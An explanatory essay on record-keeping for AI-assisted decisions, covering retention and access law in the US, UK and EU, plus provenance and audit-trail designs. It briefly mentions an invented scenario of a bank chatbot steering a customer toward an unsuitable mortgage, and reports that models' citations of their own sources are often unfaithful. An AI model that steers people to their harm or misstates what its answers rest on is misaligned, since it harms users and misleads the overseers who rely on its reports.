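Copying has legitimate uses. A list of allergies should be the same every day, and a new doctor may be glad to find the patient's history in one place. But if one note wrongly records that a patient has diabetes, copies of the mistake can remain after someone corrects the original. A reader who finds the diagnosis in 15 notes may think that 15 doctors confirmed it. Steinkamp and colleagues didn't measure how often copying harmed patients, and their figures come from a single health system.

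Rule and colleagues (2021) found a similar trend in 2.7 million outpatient notes from an academic medical centre, where the median length rose from 401 words in 2009 to 642 in 2018. Doctors had typed only 29% of the text in the 2018 notes themselves, and the rest came from templates or copying.

American doctors had long blamed lengthy notes on billing rules, which based their pay partly on what they documented. In 2021 new rules removed much of that requirement for outpatient visits. Apathy and colleagues (2022) studied several hundred healthcare organisations and found no meaningful change in the length of notes or the time clinicians spent on them. These early results suggest that relaxing a rule won't by itself shorten the documents people had been writing to satisfy it, though habits and templates may have changed later.

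Researchers could at least identify the duplicates because the words were identical. A language model often rewords a note when updating it. The new version may add no information, but a search for matching text won't reveal its source. A series of AI-written briefs could have the same problem if each one uses the last as a source. By the fourth brief on the invented bridge, the statement that the crack is stable might appear in four different wordings, all based on one old inspection.

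### What people stop saying when someone is recording

A fuller record could also change the discussion it is meant to preserve. The best evidence comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. Its staff had long taped meetings to help them write the minutes, but most members didn't know that the staff also kept transcripts. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, chairman Alan Greenspan disclosed that the transcripts existed. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish them with a five-year delay.

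Members of the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) suddenly learned that outsiders would read their exact words, and researchers had transcripts from before and after. In *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (2018), Hansen, McMahon and Prat compared the two periods using a topic model, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to appear together, such as words about inflation or employment. The model then estimates how much of each speech concerns each group. They also counted features such as questions and references to numbers.

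The economy and the committee's membership also changed between the two periods, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have been unreliable. The researchers therefore compared new members with experienced ones. New members were still establishing their reputations and had more reason to worry about the transcripts, so if publication changed behaviour, it should have changed theirs the most.

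Publication seems to have made new members better informed and more conformist. When the committee discussed the state of the economy, they covered more topics and cited more data, which suggests that they prepared more carefully. When it discussed what to do, they took less part in the back-and-forth and stayed closer to Greenspan's language.

To find out which effect mattered more, the researchers measured whether other members, and Greenspan in particular, later took up the topics a member had raised. New members' influence rose after 1993, so the researchers concluded that the benefit of better preparation probably outweighed the loss from conformity. This is a reasonable measure of who shaped the conversation, but not of whether the committee set better interest rates or how many doubts members kept to themselves. Meade and Stasavage (2008) had earlier found that members became less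 willing to voice disagreement with Greenspan's proposals after 1993.

The committee's members were experts who had to attend and speak, and they knew that nobody outside would read the transcripts for five years. Officials with more choice may move their discussions to places where they aren't recorded. In September 2022 the Securities and Exchange Commission announced penalties of more than $1.1 billion against 16 Wall Street firms whose staff, including senior executives, had discussed business in text messages on their own phones. The firms were legally required to keep those messages but had not kept most of them.

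Governments have had similar trouble. In *Behind the Screens* (2022), Britain's Information Commissioner reported that ministers and staff at the health department had extensively used private email and WhatsApp accounts during the pandemic. The Scottish government announced in 2024 that its staff would stop using messaging apps for official business, after ministers and officials had deleted pandemic messages that a public inquiry wanted to see.

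Some people use private channels for convenience rather than to avoid scrutiny. Messaging apps are quick, and many officials worked from home during the pandemic. When a parliamentary committee reviewed Britain's freedom of information law in 2012, former ministers and senior civil servants told it that people had become afraid to write things down. The committee could not conclude with certainty that the law had caused this. People who avoid making records leave little evidence that they did, so the effect could be larger than researchers can measure, but it could also be mostly an impression.

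Workplace AI assistants may extend the problem to something closer to private thought. The invented engineer might want to ask, "What is the worst that could happen if I keep the bridge open?" This is an excellent question, but it would look very bad in court if the bridge failed. If she knows that her employer keeps every prompt, she may not ask it, or may ask a chatbot on her own phone. Her employer's record would then omit the question, and later readers would wrongly conclude that she had never considered the worst case.

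### What AI makes easier, and what it makes harder

Columbia, the Iraq dossier and the copied medical notes all suggest that a summary should lead readers back to the evidence. AI can make this much easier. A tool can link each sentence to a page, compare a brief with its source and list the caveats the brief left out, work that would have taken one of Butler's officials days. But officials may also start to summarise summaries. If one tool condenses an inspection report, a second condenses the county's reports and a third drafts the director's briefing, each can drop a qualification without anyone deciding to remove it.

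The Nimrod's approvals and the copied hospital notes are also evidence that signatures become meaningless when documents are too long to read. AI makes this worse, because organisations no longer have to pay consultants for years to produce a long, convincing file. Reviewers can also use AI, which could have helped with the Nimrod by listing every hazard marked "Open" within minutes. But a company could also use AI to write a safety case and its customer could use AI to write the review, without any engineer reading either document.

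Engineers didn't keep up design rationale records because the work took time and mainly helped other people. Reducing that work is AI's clearest benefit, provided that it records reasons and doesn't invent them. The engineer should therefore speak or write first, even if only for a minute, and let the tool organise her words. If the tool goes first, it will fill the "reasons" box with something sensible whether or not she had any reasons, and a manager who checks only for empty boxes will think that engineers are now recording their reasons.

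AI helps least with candour. The engineers who worried about Columbia had email, and the members of the Federal Reserve's committee had every opportunity to object, but they needed to believe that an objection was welcome and wouldn't be used against them. A tool that transcribes every meeting and saves every prompt gives people more reason to be careful about what they say. NASA's dissent procedure and the Federal Reserve's five-year delay in releasing transcripts are at least attempts to protect people who speak on the record, and an organisation that records more because of AI will probably need more such protections.

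## What does the law require to be kept, and who may see it?

Records, access and privacy laws constrain an organisation's choice of how much of an AI exchange to keep. For US government agencies, the main law is the Federal Records Act, which requires them to make and preserve records that adequately document their decisions. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (Fischer, 2026) is a memorandum on how the Act applies to prompts, answers, logs and software. Fischer, the government's acting chief records officer, sent it to agencies on 21 August.

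The National Archives holds that using AI does not in itself create a federal record. Text is a record only if an agency made or received it in the course of public business and has preserved it, or should, as evidence of what the agency did or for the information it contains. Material is more likely to qualify if the agency used it in official business, relied on it in making a decision, circulated it, built it into one of its systems, controlled it, or needed it for legal or business reasons. The National Archives does not assign weights to these factors, and each agency judges its own material.

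Whether the text is a record also depends on where it is stored. Answers that remain on the servers of ChatGPT or Claude aren't necessarily records, because the agency hasn't "received" them until someone saves them in an agency system and uses them for official purposes. Prompts are likely to be records if the agency has saved them in its own system and someone has also circulated them or used them for more than personal convenience. An agency can log everything its employees do with an AI tool without creating a record, but the log becomes one if, say, security staff extract it to investigate an employee.

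Agencies may destroy records only under a schedule that the National Archives has approved, and some schedules set very short retention periods. A "transitory" record is one the agency needs for less than 180 days and not for any legal or financial obligation, and the agency may destroy it once it is no longer needed. An "intermediary" record is one staff used to create a later record, and the agency may destroy it once the later one exists. Other AI material follows the schedule for its type, so an agency keeps an AI-written report as long as any other report of that kind.

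### A private question, a circulated brief and an unshared draft

Suppose the invented bridge stands in a national park and the engineer works for a federal agency. The evening before she asks for the brief, she asks the tool why strain gauges drift, reads the answer and does nothing with it. In a very similar scenario from the National Archives, an employee explores topics for a white paper, changes her focus, and never uses or shares her early questions. Those questions are probably not records, even though she had switched on a feature that logs them. The engineer could likewise delete her question whenever she liked.

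The brief she sends to two colleagues and then acts on is a record on almost any reading of the law. The prompt behind it is less clearly a record, though a later reader would need it to learn why the brief never discusses closure. Using a prompt to produce an official brief is arguably official use, but the prompt counts as a record only if the agency also saved it in one of its own systems. The National Archives says an agency may decide to make staff keep the prompts they use to search for records in freedom-of-information cases, since the agency may later have to prove what it searched for. The Archives sets no similar rule for prompts used to write briefs.

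The hardest case is a draft that shaped the decision but that only one person saw. Suppose the engineer rejected the tool's first draft, which recommended closure, but added weekly measurements to the weight limit because of it. The engineer's reliance on the draft counts towards treating it as a record, but the National Archives lists uncirculated preliminary drafts among the working files that may not be records. This draft is probably a record, because the exception for an employee's rough notes covers only notes that nobody relied on.

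The agency might still treat the draft as intermediary and destroy it once the final brief existed. The schedule for intermediary records excludes material that an agency needs as evidence of decision-making, but a records officer who read only the memorandum's looser, one-sentence summary could miss this. The larger problem is that only the engineer could know that the draft existed and influenced her, and the experiments on introspection suggest that she may not know about the influence. Whether the draft should be kept therefore depends on whether it influenced her, which is what a later reader would hope to learn from it.

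### The case against the memorandum, and the case for limits

A month after the memorandum appeared, Ramzanali and Mullins (2026), in *Federal Employees' AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, an article in the law and policy journal Just Security, objected that agencies that don't record their AI interactions effectively shield their decisions from oversight. LoMonte (2026), in *Data Deserts and the Duty to Document*, points out that freedom-of-information laws entitle people to documents rather than information, so they offer no recourse when an agency never wrote something down. He considers a legal duty to create the data that oversight needs. His examples are missing statistics, such as how often US postal trucks crash, but an unsaved AI exchange leaves the same kind of gap.

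The factors give the objection some support. A chat is more likely to count as a record if an agency system captures it, and the agency controls what it captures. An official who works in a chat window and pastes only the finished text into a document leaves less behind that would qualify. But the National Archives reminds agencies that their policies must document how they form and carry out basic decisions, including substantive decisions reached orally or electronically. If a chat is the only evidence of why an agency chose one option, losing it could breach that duty even if nobody ever saved the chat. The National Archives doesn't explain, however, how a records officer would find out that such a chat existed.

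Agencies never kept every scribbled note, and there are practical reasons not to keep every AI exchange, starting with volume. FedScoop's *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* quotes an official's figure of more than 3.4 million AI users across government in May 2026. If each typed ten prompts per working day (an invented rate), agencies would have more than 34 million exchanges to assess each working day, most of them about the wording of emails. Keeping everything would also create a large store of sensitive material that someone could steal, and could make the few important exchanges harder to find. Staff might also be less candid if they knew every exchange was kept.

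These are good reasons to discard the question about strain gauges, but much weaker reasons to discard the unshared draft. Only a small fraction of exchanges contribute to a consequential decision, and an agency could keep just those.

The President's own records come under a different law, the Presidential Records Act. After TIME reported that President Trump had asked Elon Musk's chatbot Grok how Venezuelans might react if US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, two senior House Democrats wrote to the President on 28 October 2026. MeriTalk's *House Democrats Demand White House Preserve AI Chatbot Records* reports that they argued prompts and answers "plainly fall within the definition of presidential records". The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026) notes that no evidence has emerged that the chatbot determined the later operation, and reports a White House official's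 statement that the administration preserves all records the law requires. The law's requirements are in dispute. DRG News (2026) reports that two organisations sued in April over a Justice Department opinion that declared the Act unconstitutional and concluded that the President "need not further comply" with it.

### Asking to see a chat

An agency's legal duty to keep a chat is separate from an outsider's right to read it. The federal Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) covers "agency records". Under the Supreme Court's two-part test, as set out in the National Law Review, the agency must have created or obtained the material and must control it when the request arrives. Courts look at whether staff relied on the material, whether it became part of the agency's files, and whether the agency can use or dispose of it.

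In the closest precedent, a federal appeals court held in 2021 that browser histories saved automatically on government computers were not agency records, because the agencies hadn't used them and employees largely controlled whether to delete them. A chat in which an official asks for a comparison of policy options and uses the answer seems more likely to qualify, especially if the agency runs the tool and sets its retention period. The status of chats on an official's personal account is less certain, and chats that only the vendor holds are the hardest to obtain.

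As of September 2026, no court had published a decision applying FOIA or a state records law to officials' chatbot conversations, according to the media lawyer Steve Zansberg in the Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition's *Are the government's conversations with AI accessible under public records laws* (2026). Agencies have responded very differently to requests for these records. The Texas Department of Transportation released many conversations. Reporters used chats released by two Washington cities to establish that half of a letter from the mayor of Bellingham came word for word from ChatGPT. Democracy Forward, a legal advocacy group, obtained records confirming that the Department of Veterans Affairs used AI in repealing guidance documents, but the federal housing department refused its request for the prompts and answers behind a policy.

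The housing department relied on an exemption for deliberations that precede a decision. Congress meant this exemption to let officials discuss ideas freely, and it expires only after 25 years. But it can cover early drafts, rejected options and the questions an official asked, which are the best evidence of what caused a decision. An outsider can therefore often obtain the finished justification but be refused the material that would show whether it came before the decision.

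The most detailed ruling so far comes from Pennsylvania's Office of Open Records, which hears appeals when state agencies refuse requests. WPSU's *Public access to Pennsylvania officials' AI conversations may be limited* (2026) describes how the public broadcaster WITF asked more than two dozen agencies for employees' ChatGPT logs. The governor's office replied that these were personal working papers and internal deliberations, and the Office of Open Records largely agreed. According to the National Law Review, the exemption for personal papers covered conversations that employees had kept to themselves, but not all of those that they had shared or that the state had reviewed as part of a pilot. This is roughly the same distinction the National Archives makes between private and circulated material, so unshared drafts are again the most likely to be exempt.

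Pennsylvania did release one log from the pilot. An employee had asked ChatGPT to summarise an article on reforming local land-use rules, then asked whether other states had succeeded. The governor's later housing plan uses similar language. His administration told WPSU that the summary "did not meaningfully influence decision-making", and WPSU notes that housing advocates commonly make these proposals. An outsider with both documents still can't tell whether the summary influenced the plan, because ideas that many people share could have come from many sources.

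Other logs reveal more. Raw Story's *'Reword this without sound like we broke the law'* (2026) takes its title from a request that a city manager in Georgia made to ChatGPT after his city passed an ordinance on data centres without a public hearing. The news site Transformer, which obtained the logs, found that the chatbot had also written most of the ordinance. The request shows what the manager was worried about, which the reworded text would have hidden, but it doesn't prove that the city broke the law.

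Some authorities define public records much more broadly than the National Archives does. Washington State Archives' *Are Generative AI Interactions Public Records?* (2024) includes any prompt or output that relates to public business, whether or not anyone relied on it or circulated it. UNC School of Government's *The Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and the Public Records Act* takes a similar view of North Carolina law, under which officials may not destroy prompts except under a retention schedule. Under either approach, the invented engineer's idle question about strain gauges would be a public record.

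British guidance is also broad. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates information rights, says in *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence* that the Freedom of Information Act covers whatever staff at a public authority generate with AI for work, along with their prompts. If the tool keeps past conversations, the authority must search it when a request covers them. The ICO also tells authorities to move official material from the tool into their own records system, with a suitable retention period. The guidance makes no exception for wrong answers. The Home Office can still argue that an exemption protects the prompt used for its asylum summaries, but under this guidance it would struggle to argue that the prompt falls outside the Act.

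### What the EU AI Act adds

Records and access laws apply to documents that an organisation already holds. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 instead requires certain AI systems to produce a log. Its main duties concern "high-risk" systems, chiefly those with sensitive uses listed in an annex, such as assessing job applicants, creditworthiness, eligibility for public benefits and asylum claims. These duties bind the provider, who develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

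Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The recorded events must help to identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and to monitor it in use. The Act lists what the log must hold only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. That list includes the times of each use, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. For other systems, the provider has room to decide which events are relevant, and Article 12 doesn't expressly require the log to include the full text of prompts or answers.

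Article 19 requires providers, and Article 26 requires deployers, to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Regulators can demand the logs, but the Act gives the person affected by a decision no right to read them. In the invented bridge example, the outsider arrives after eighteen months, so an organisation that kept the log for only six months could have deleted it a year earlier.

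Under Article 86, an affected person can ask the deployer for a "clear and meaningful" explanation of the AI system's role in the decision procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies if the deployer based the decision on the output of a listed high-risk system and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It doesn't apply where other EU law already provides the same right.

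Many AI-written briefs would fall outside all of these duties. A general office assistant does not become high-risk just because an official uses it, though an organisation that adapts one for a listed purpose can take on the provider's duties. Even a tool with a listed purpose may be exempt if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a preparatory task and doesn't profile people. A ministry in the EU that used AI to summarise asylum interviews might claim this exception, but the claim would be weak if its caseworkers based their decisions on the summaries, as critics of the British tool suspect British caseworkers do.

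The hypothetical haulier would have an even weaker claim under Article 86. A tool that summarises inspection reports for an engineer probably isn't high-risk. If it counted as a safety component in the management of road traffic, it would be on the high-risk list, but the article excludes that whole category.

The logging duties do not apply yet. Amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026). Article 86 is in a different chapter and may formally apply already, but it has little practical effect without the rules that define a high-risk system, which were also postponed.

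### A log of events is not a record of reasons

Even if the AI Act covered the invented bridge and the county complied fully, the county's log wouldn't show why the engineer preferred a weight limit to closure. The Act also requires deployers to assign competent, trained people to oversee high-risk systems, but those people don't have to write down what they checked or why they agreed with the output.

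An Article 86 explanation comes closer to a human reason, but the deployer gives it only on request, and the article doesn't require anyone to write it when the decision is made. A benefits office could write its explanation a year after refusing a claim, when the refusal is already under challenge. Courts rightly distrust reasons written after the fact. An office that kept no notes at the time could ask a language model for an explanation as clear and meaningful as one based on such notes.

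### Explanations under data-protection law

European data-protection law has offered a right to explanation for longer, though for a narrower set of decisions. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people ask an organisation for the personal data it holds about them. If a decision is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects, they can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

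The EU Court of Justice explained what this means in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check by the firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles the firm had actually applied to her data to reach its result. Neither a mathematical formula nor a description of every step in the computation would be enough, but it might be enough to tell her to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. A firm that claims trade secrecy has to submit the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which weighs the firm's interest against the customer's.

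The judgment comes close to the sixth question for any decision record, which is what would have changed the decision. It also entitles the customer to the principles the firm actually applied, so the explanation has to be faithful. A language model's own account of its output would often fail that standard. An organisation could do better by rerunning the case with one detail changed, as Arcuschin and colleagues did with loan applications, provided it still had the same model and inputs.

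The right covers only decisions that are "solely" automated, so it doesn't cover most AI-written briefs, where an official still makes the decision. The same court's earlier SCHUFA judgment (C-634/21, December 2023) narrows this gap by treating a credit score as itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to grant a contract. A lawyer could try the same argument against a ministry whose officials adopt nearly every recommendation in their briefs. Measurements of how much weight staff give to AI advice would then become evidence. It is still unclear whether a court would extend a ruling about scores to written briefs.

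In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the equivalent rules, with effect from February 2026. Its safeguards apply to significant decisions that use personal data and are made without "meaningful human involvement". The organisation must tell the person about the decision and let her make representations, contest it and obtain human intervention. A signature without real review shouldn't count as meaningful involvement, and an organisation that kept no record of its review would have trouble proving that it took place.

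UK guidance goes further than these rules. *Explaining decisions made with AI*, which the ICO and the Alan Turing Institute published in 2020, also covers decisions that AI only assists. It recommends six kinds of explanation, including the reasons for the outcome, who was responsible, and what data went into the decision. An organisation that followed it would answer several of a later reader's questions, but the guidance is not legally binding and sets no fixed period for keeping the answers.

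The right to see one's own data may be more useful to people described in a brief, because it doesn't depend on how automated the decision was. An asylum applicant in Britain who learned that a summary of her interview existed could in principle ask for it, if the Home Office still had it. The Home Office could refuse if disclosure would prejudice immigration control. The right doesn't help the haulier, because a brief about a cracked girder contains no personal data about him.

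### Duties to delete and rights to withhold

The same data-protection law, the GDPR, also limits what organisations may keep. They may hold no more personal data than their purpose requires, for no longer than necessary, and people can sometimes demand erasure. An asylum interview may describe torture, illness and political beliefs, so every extra copy in a prompt, draft or log carries a risk. Erasure has exceptions, including for data needed to meet a legal obligation or defend a legal claim. A ministry can rely on these if it has worked out in advance what it must keep and why, but the possibility that logs might be useful someday is a poor reason to keep them.

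Vendors often design AI tools to keep records only briefly, which suits privacy and security. Mondaq's *Ephemerality And Managing Records In The Age Of AI* asks what happens when an investigator wants the output behind a business decision and nobody kept it. Private companies face this problem mainly in litigation, since freedom-of-information laws generally don't apply to them. Katten's *Your AI Chats May Be Discoverable* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that US courts generally treat prompts and answers like any other electronic evidence. Once a company has a duty to preserve evidence for a case, it must keep the relevant prompts and answers, including those on a vendor's servers that its staff can retrieve.

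That duty can override a promise to delete. In May 2025, a judge in a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs it would otherwise have deleted, even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law required it. OpenAI objected that this meant keeping billions of conversations, but the district judge upheld the order. OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended that September.

Legal privilege, by contrast, lets people refuse to show material they have kept. It protects confidential communications between clients and lawyers. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), a defendant had used a public AI tool to prepare memoranda after receiving a grand jury subpoena. The National Law Review reports that the court found at least two of the three elements of the privilege missing, because he had communicated with the tool and not with his lawyers, and the tool's privacy policy undermined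 any claim that the exchange was confidential.

In the United States, the work-product doctrine separately protects lawyers' preparations for a case. Duane Morris' *What Happens In AI Tools Doesn't Stay In AI Tools* (2026) describes a June 2026 ruling in which a Texas court mostly upheld this protection for a party's ChatGPT conversations but imposed some disclosure duties. (The firm represented one of the parties.) An organisation wanting to keep its AI exchanges from opponents might therefore route sensitive ones through its lawyers, and the file an outsider sees would then lack the most difficult discussion.

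A party that uses AI work as evidence can lose the right to withhold the prompts and outputs behind it. *Your AI Prompts Aren't 'Thinking'* (Cox and Dabdoub, 2026) describes a case in which the court ordered a party that planned to rely on an AI-driven investigation to produce every prompt and output, including the unsuccessful attempts: "If you're supplying the numerator, the other side is entitled to discover the denominator." The same reasoning fits an official who asks for three drafts and files the one she likes. Outside litigation, however, no rule clearly requires her to keep the other two.

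The main duties compare as follows.

| Duty | Material covered | Retention period | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Federal Records Act | AI material that qualifies as a record, with reliance, circulation and capture as factors | As the schedule for that type of document provides; transitory and intermediary records may go much sooner | Agency staff and successors, Congress, authorised investigators |
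| US Freedom of Information Act | Material the agency created or obtained, and controls when the request arrives | None of its own | Anyone, subject to exemptions, including one for deliberations |
| Washington State records law | Prompts and outputs about public business | State retention schedules | Anyone, subject to exemptions |
| UK Freedom of Information Act | Work-related prompts and outputs that the authority holds | None of its own; the ICO advises authorities to set one | Anyone, subject to exemptions |
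| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 (from December 2027 for listed uses) | Automatic logs of high-risk systems | At least six months, unless other law provides otherwise | Provider and deployer for the logs they control; regulators on request |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision | None | The affected person, on request |
| GDPR | Personal data; also the logic of solely automated decisions | No longer than necessary | The person whom the data concern |
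| UK data-protection law | Personal data; also information about significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | No longer than necessary | The person whom the data concern, subject to exemptions |
| US civil litigation | Relevant prompts, outputs and account settings | From when the duty to preserve begins until the case ends | The opposing party, unless privilege or work-product protection applies |

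## How can a usable record be built around an AI-written brief?

An organisation that keeps only what the law requires may end up with a log and a brief but no record of why a decision was made. It has to plan a usable record, and some of that work comes before anyone prompts the tool.

*Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) sets a standard close to the outsider test from auditing. The record must be true, and a reader with only the record and the items it cites must be able to explain the decision, see how far anyone may rely on it, work through it again and challenge it. The point about reliance adds to the six questions. An order that keeps the invented bridge open to light vehicles until September doesn't establish that the bridge is sound, but a later brief could easily cite it as if it did. The record should therefore include a line on what the decision does not establish. Brandes, an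 independent researcher, derives the standard from the uses of a record and doesn't claim that such records improve decisions.

### Choosing which decisions get a full record

Staff can't document everything in full, and they can't easily pick out the important cases, since a decision that later matters may look routine at the time. The organisation can instead set a rule in advance for how much to record for each type of decision. This should depend on how much harm a mistake could do, how hard it would be to reverse, how much room the facts leave for judgement, and whether the brief recommends a course of action or only supplies background. The decision about the invented bridge would need a full record on all four criteria, but a brief on when to repaint its railings wouldn't need one, even if it were just as long.

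### Before the engineer asks for a brief

The county has to keep each document as it stood when the tool searched the folder. It can save copies, or save only the version numbers if its document store numbers every version and never overwrites one. It also needs a dated list of everything in the folder, with a note of which documents the engineer's account could open.

The engineer then writes down her own view, for the reasons the anchoring experiments suggest. She should do this before she requests the brief, not just before she reads it, so that readers can also check whether the wording of her request reflected a view she already held. If an assistant types the request for her, the record should name the assistant.

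### Saving what the tool received and wrote

*AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026) lists what a later reader may need when a decision depends on a model's output, including the model's name and version, the exact input, the settings, any estimate of uncertainty, and the rule that turned the output into an action. For a brief, the exact input includes the retrieved passages and the hidden instructions as well as the engineer's request. A county that rents its tool may be unable to get all of this. It should write "not available from the vendor" in any field it can't fill, so that a later reader doesn't think the information was lost. The county will also have to choose its own format, since *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in AI applications, reports that there is no standard format for the provenance of individual outputs.

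Next, the tool or a person links each claim in the brief to the passage that supports it. If the model supplies the links, they need to be checked. In *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026), a model named the sentences behind its answers, but about half the time the same model did not reach the same answer when given those sentences alone. A county could run this test on its briefs automatically, but someone should still read the passages behind the few claims the decision depends on.

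The county also keeps every draft, including those the engineer rejected, and she edits in software that saves versions.

### A list of what the tool missed

Software can compare the dated list of the invented folder with the retrieval log and print, beneath the brief, the titles of the 28 documents that the tool never opened. Four of the invented entries might look like this:

| Document | Type | Date | Can the tool search its text? |
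|---|---|---|---|
| Structure 4417, site memo | Inspection | 12 February, this year | No, poor scan |
| Railing contract | Contract | Five years ago | Yes |
| Letter from a cycling club | Correspondence | Last summer | Yes |
| Deck drawings | Drawing | Year of construction | No, image |

The brief relies on an inspection report from 12 November. An engineer who sees a later inspection on the list of unread documents has an obvious reason to open it. She would then learn before signing that the crack had grown from 60 to 62 millimetres, and could take that into account in her decision.

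Someone can read 28 titles in a few minutes, but nobody would read 28,000, so for a large collection the county would have to decide in advance which documents every brief must cover, such as all inspections from the past two years, and list only the ones the tool missed. Neither list helps if someone filed the memo under the wrong bridge.

The comparison works because the document store compiles its list independently of the AI tool. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, makes the general argument with an invented firm that uses an AI agent, a program that takes actions by itself, to send emails. An auditor can't find an unlogged email in the agent's own log, so they have to compare that log with the log of the mail gateway, which every outgoing email must pass through.

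### Recording the decision

The engineer now records what she decided, which options she rejected, her reasons, any dissent, and what would make her reverse the decision. The conditions for reversal should include a measurement or an event, a date, and the name of someone who will check.

Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Commits*, point out that an approval kept as a click or a log entry may not preserve the evidence the approver reviewed. In their design, software acts only after finding a record of the approval, with its evidence, in a ledger. The county could similarly hold its order for weight-limit signs until the engineer had completed her record. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested their design on synthetic workflows and existing records of decisions, so their results don't show how busy officials would react to it.

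Some people would probably type "n/a" in a required field. When Brandes planted a single defect in each of 164 copies of invented records, a standard format check rejected every copy with a missing required field and accepted all the others, including one whose claim, rule, scope, limits and route of challenge were blank. Legal duties don't guarantee useful content either. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain why they restrict a user's content. Brandes examined 25 such explanations from 25 platforms, and 18 had no free text saying why the item broke the rule. A language model did the first coding and Brandes checked it, so the exact count is uncertain, but the weakness is familiar. Even when software requires a field to be filled in, someone has to read the text to tell whether it gives a reason.

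### Connecting the pieces

By now the file holds dozens of items, and a reader needs to know how they relate. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published a general vocabulary for this called PROV. *PROV-DM* (2013) divides an item's history into entities, activities and agents. An entity is a thing with some fixed features, such as a document. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for what happened, and can be a person, an organisation or a piece of software.

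In the example from W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013), a blogger suspects an error in a newspaper's chart of crime figures. The provenance record lets her trace the chart to the man who compiled it for a chart company, and back through a version of the data grouped by region to the original government dataset. The primer treats each version of a document as a separate entity, which suits briefs because the draft, the edited text and the circulated copy may differ in important ways.

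For the invented bridge, the main links would be these:

| Activity | Entities used | Entity produced | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Request, folder of 40 documents | Set of 12 documents | AI tool, acting for the engineer |
| Drafting | Request, the 12 documents, hidden instructions | First draft | AI tool, acting for the engineer |
| Editing | First draft | Circulated brief | Engineer |
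| Deciding | Circulated brief, inspection memo, her earlier view | Signed decision | Engineer, acting for the county |

PROV distinguishes between using a source and deriving something from it. W3C gives the example of a painter who uses paint to mix a colour but never applies it to the canvas, so the picture doesn't derive from that paint. The tool used 12 documents, but the brief may derive from only some of them. Software can log use automatically, but derivation requires some actual influence, and W3C deliberately doesn't say how to establish it. If the file states that the brief "was derived from" the strain readings, somebody should check that claim.

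The definition of use also supports the early note. An entity can't affect an activity until the activity begins to use it, so a view the engineer recorded before the brief existed can't have come from the brief.

Researchers have begun to adapt PROV to AI. *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* describes PROV-AGENT, an extension that covers prompts, responses and decisions. *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs* (2026) uses PROV to let auditors ask which evidence supports a claim, which model version drafted it and which person approved or changed it. A small county could keep the same information without special software, using numbered files and a table like the one above.

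### An audit trail for the system

The hypothetical engineer can't document everything that affected her brief, because other people chose the model, set it up and approved it months earlier. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a three-layer architecture that covers this wider history.

The first layer records events. Small pieces of software called emitters send an entry when, for instance, a developer finishes training a model, an administrator changes the instructions it receives, or a user sends it a request. People also add their own entries. An approval records who authorised something and why. A waiver allows a departure from the normal rules, within stated limits. An attestation is a formal statement, for example that the organisation has a licence for its data. Each entry includes the name of the person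 responsible, a rationale and references to supporting documents.

The second layer stores the entries in order. People can add new entries, but any changes to earlier ones are detectable. The third layer lets auditors search the trail, compare two versions of a system and export entries as evidence. The trail can also log those exports to show who has inspected it.

The architecture is more useful than an ordinary log because it records human decisions beside technical events. Suppose the invented county's trail contains a waiver from the previous autumn, in which a manager acknowledged that the tool couldn't read poor scans reliably but allowed its use for bridges until the county could rescan its files. An investigator would know why the tool missed the memo, who had accepted that risk and whether the waiver had expired.

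But the trail records the system's history much better than the reasons for a single decision. The standard fields identify the model, the dataset and the deployment (a particular installation of the system). None identifies an individual decision, although there is a general field for details. In one of the researchers' invented scenarios, a bank's chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. The trail shows which version was running and who approved it, but the bank still has to interview staff to find out why the customer got that advice. The researchers say that a trail shows the order of events, not their causes.

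They recommend storing summaries or coded fingerprints of sensitive text instead of the text itself. That protects privacy, but a fingerprint can only confirm that a surviving copy of a prompt matches the original. If the vendor has deleted the prompt, nobody can recover it from the fingerprint. For decisions that qualify for a full record, the county should keep the text and restrict who may read it.

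Ojewale and colleagues built a small working version and showed how it connects to common AI software. They haven't yet studied whether auditors can use it to investigate a real incident. The county could adapt the design by adding a decision number to every entry and new entry types for early views, decisions and dissents.

### What a hash chain proves

The working version uses a hash chain to make changes detectable. A hash function turns any text into a short code, or fingerprint, and even a tiny change to the text produces a different fingerprint. The software calculates each fingerprint in the chain from the new entry and the previous fingerprint.

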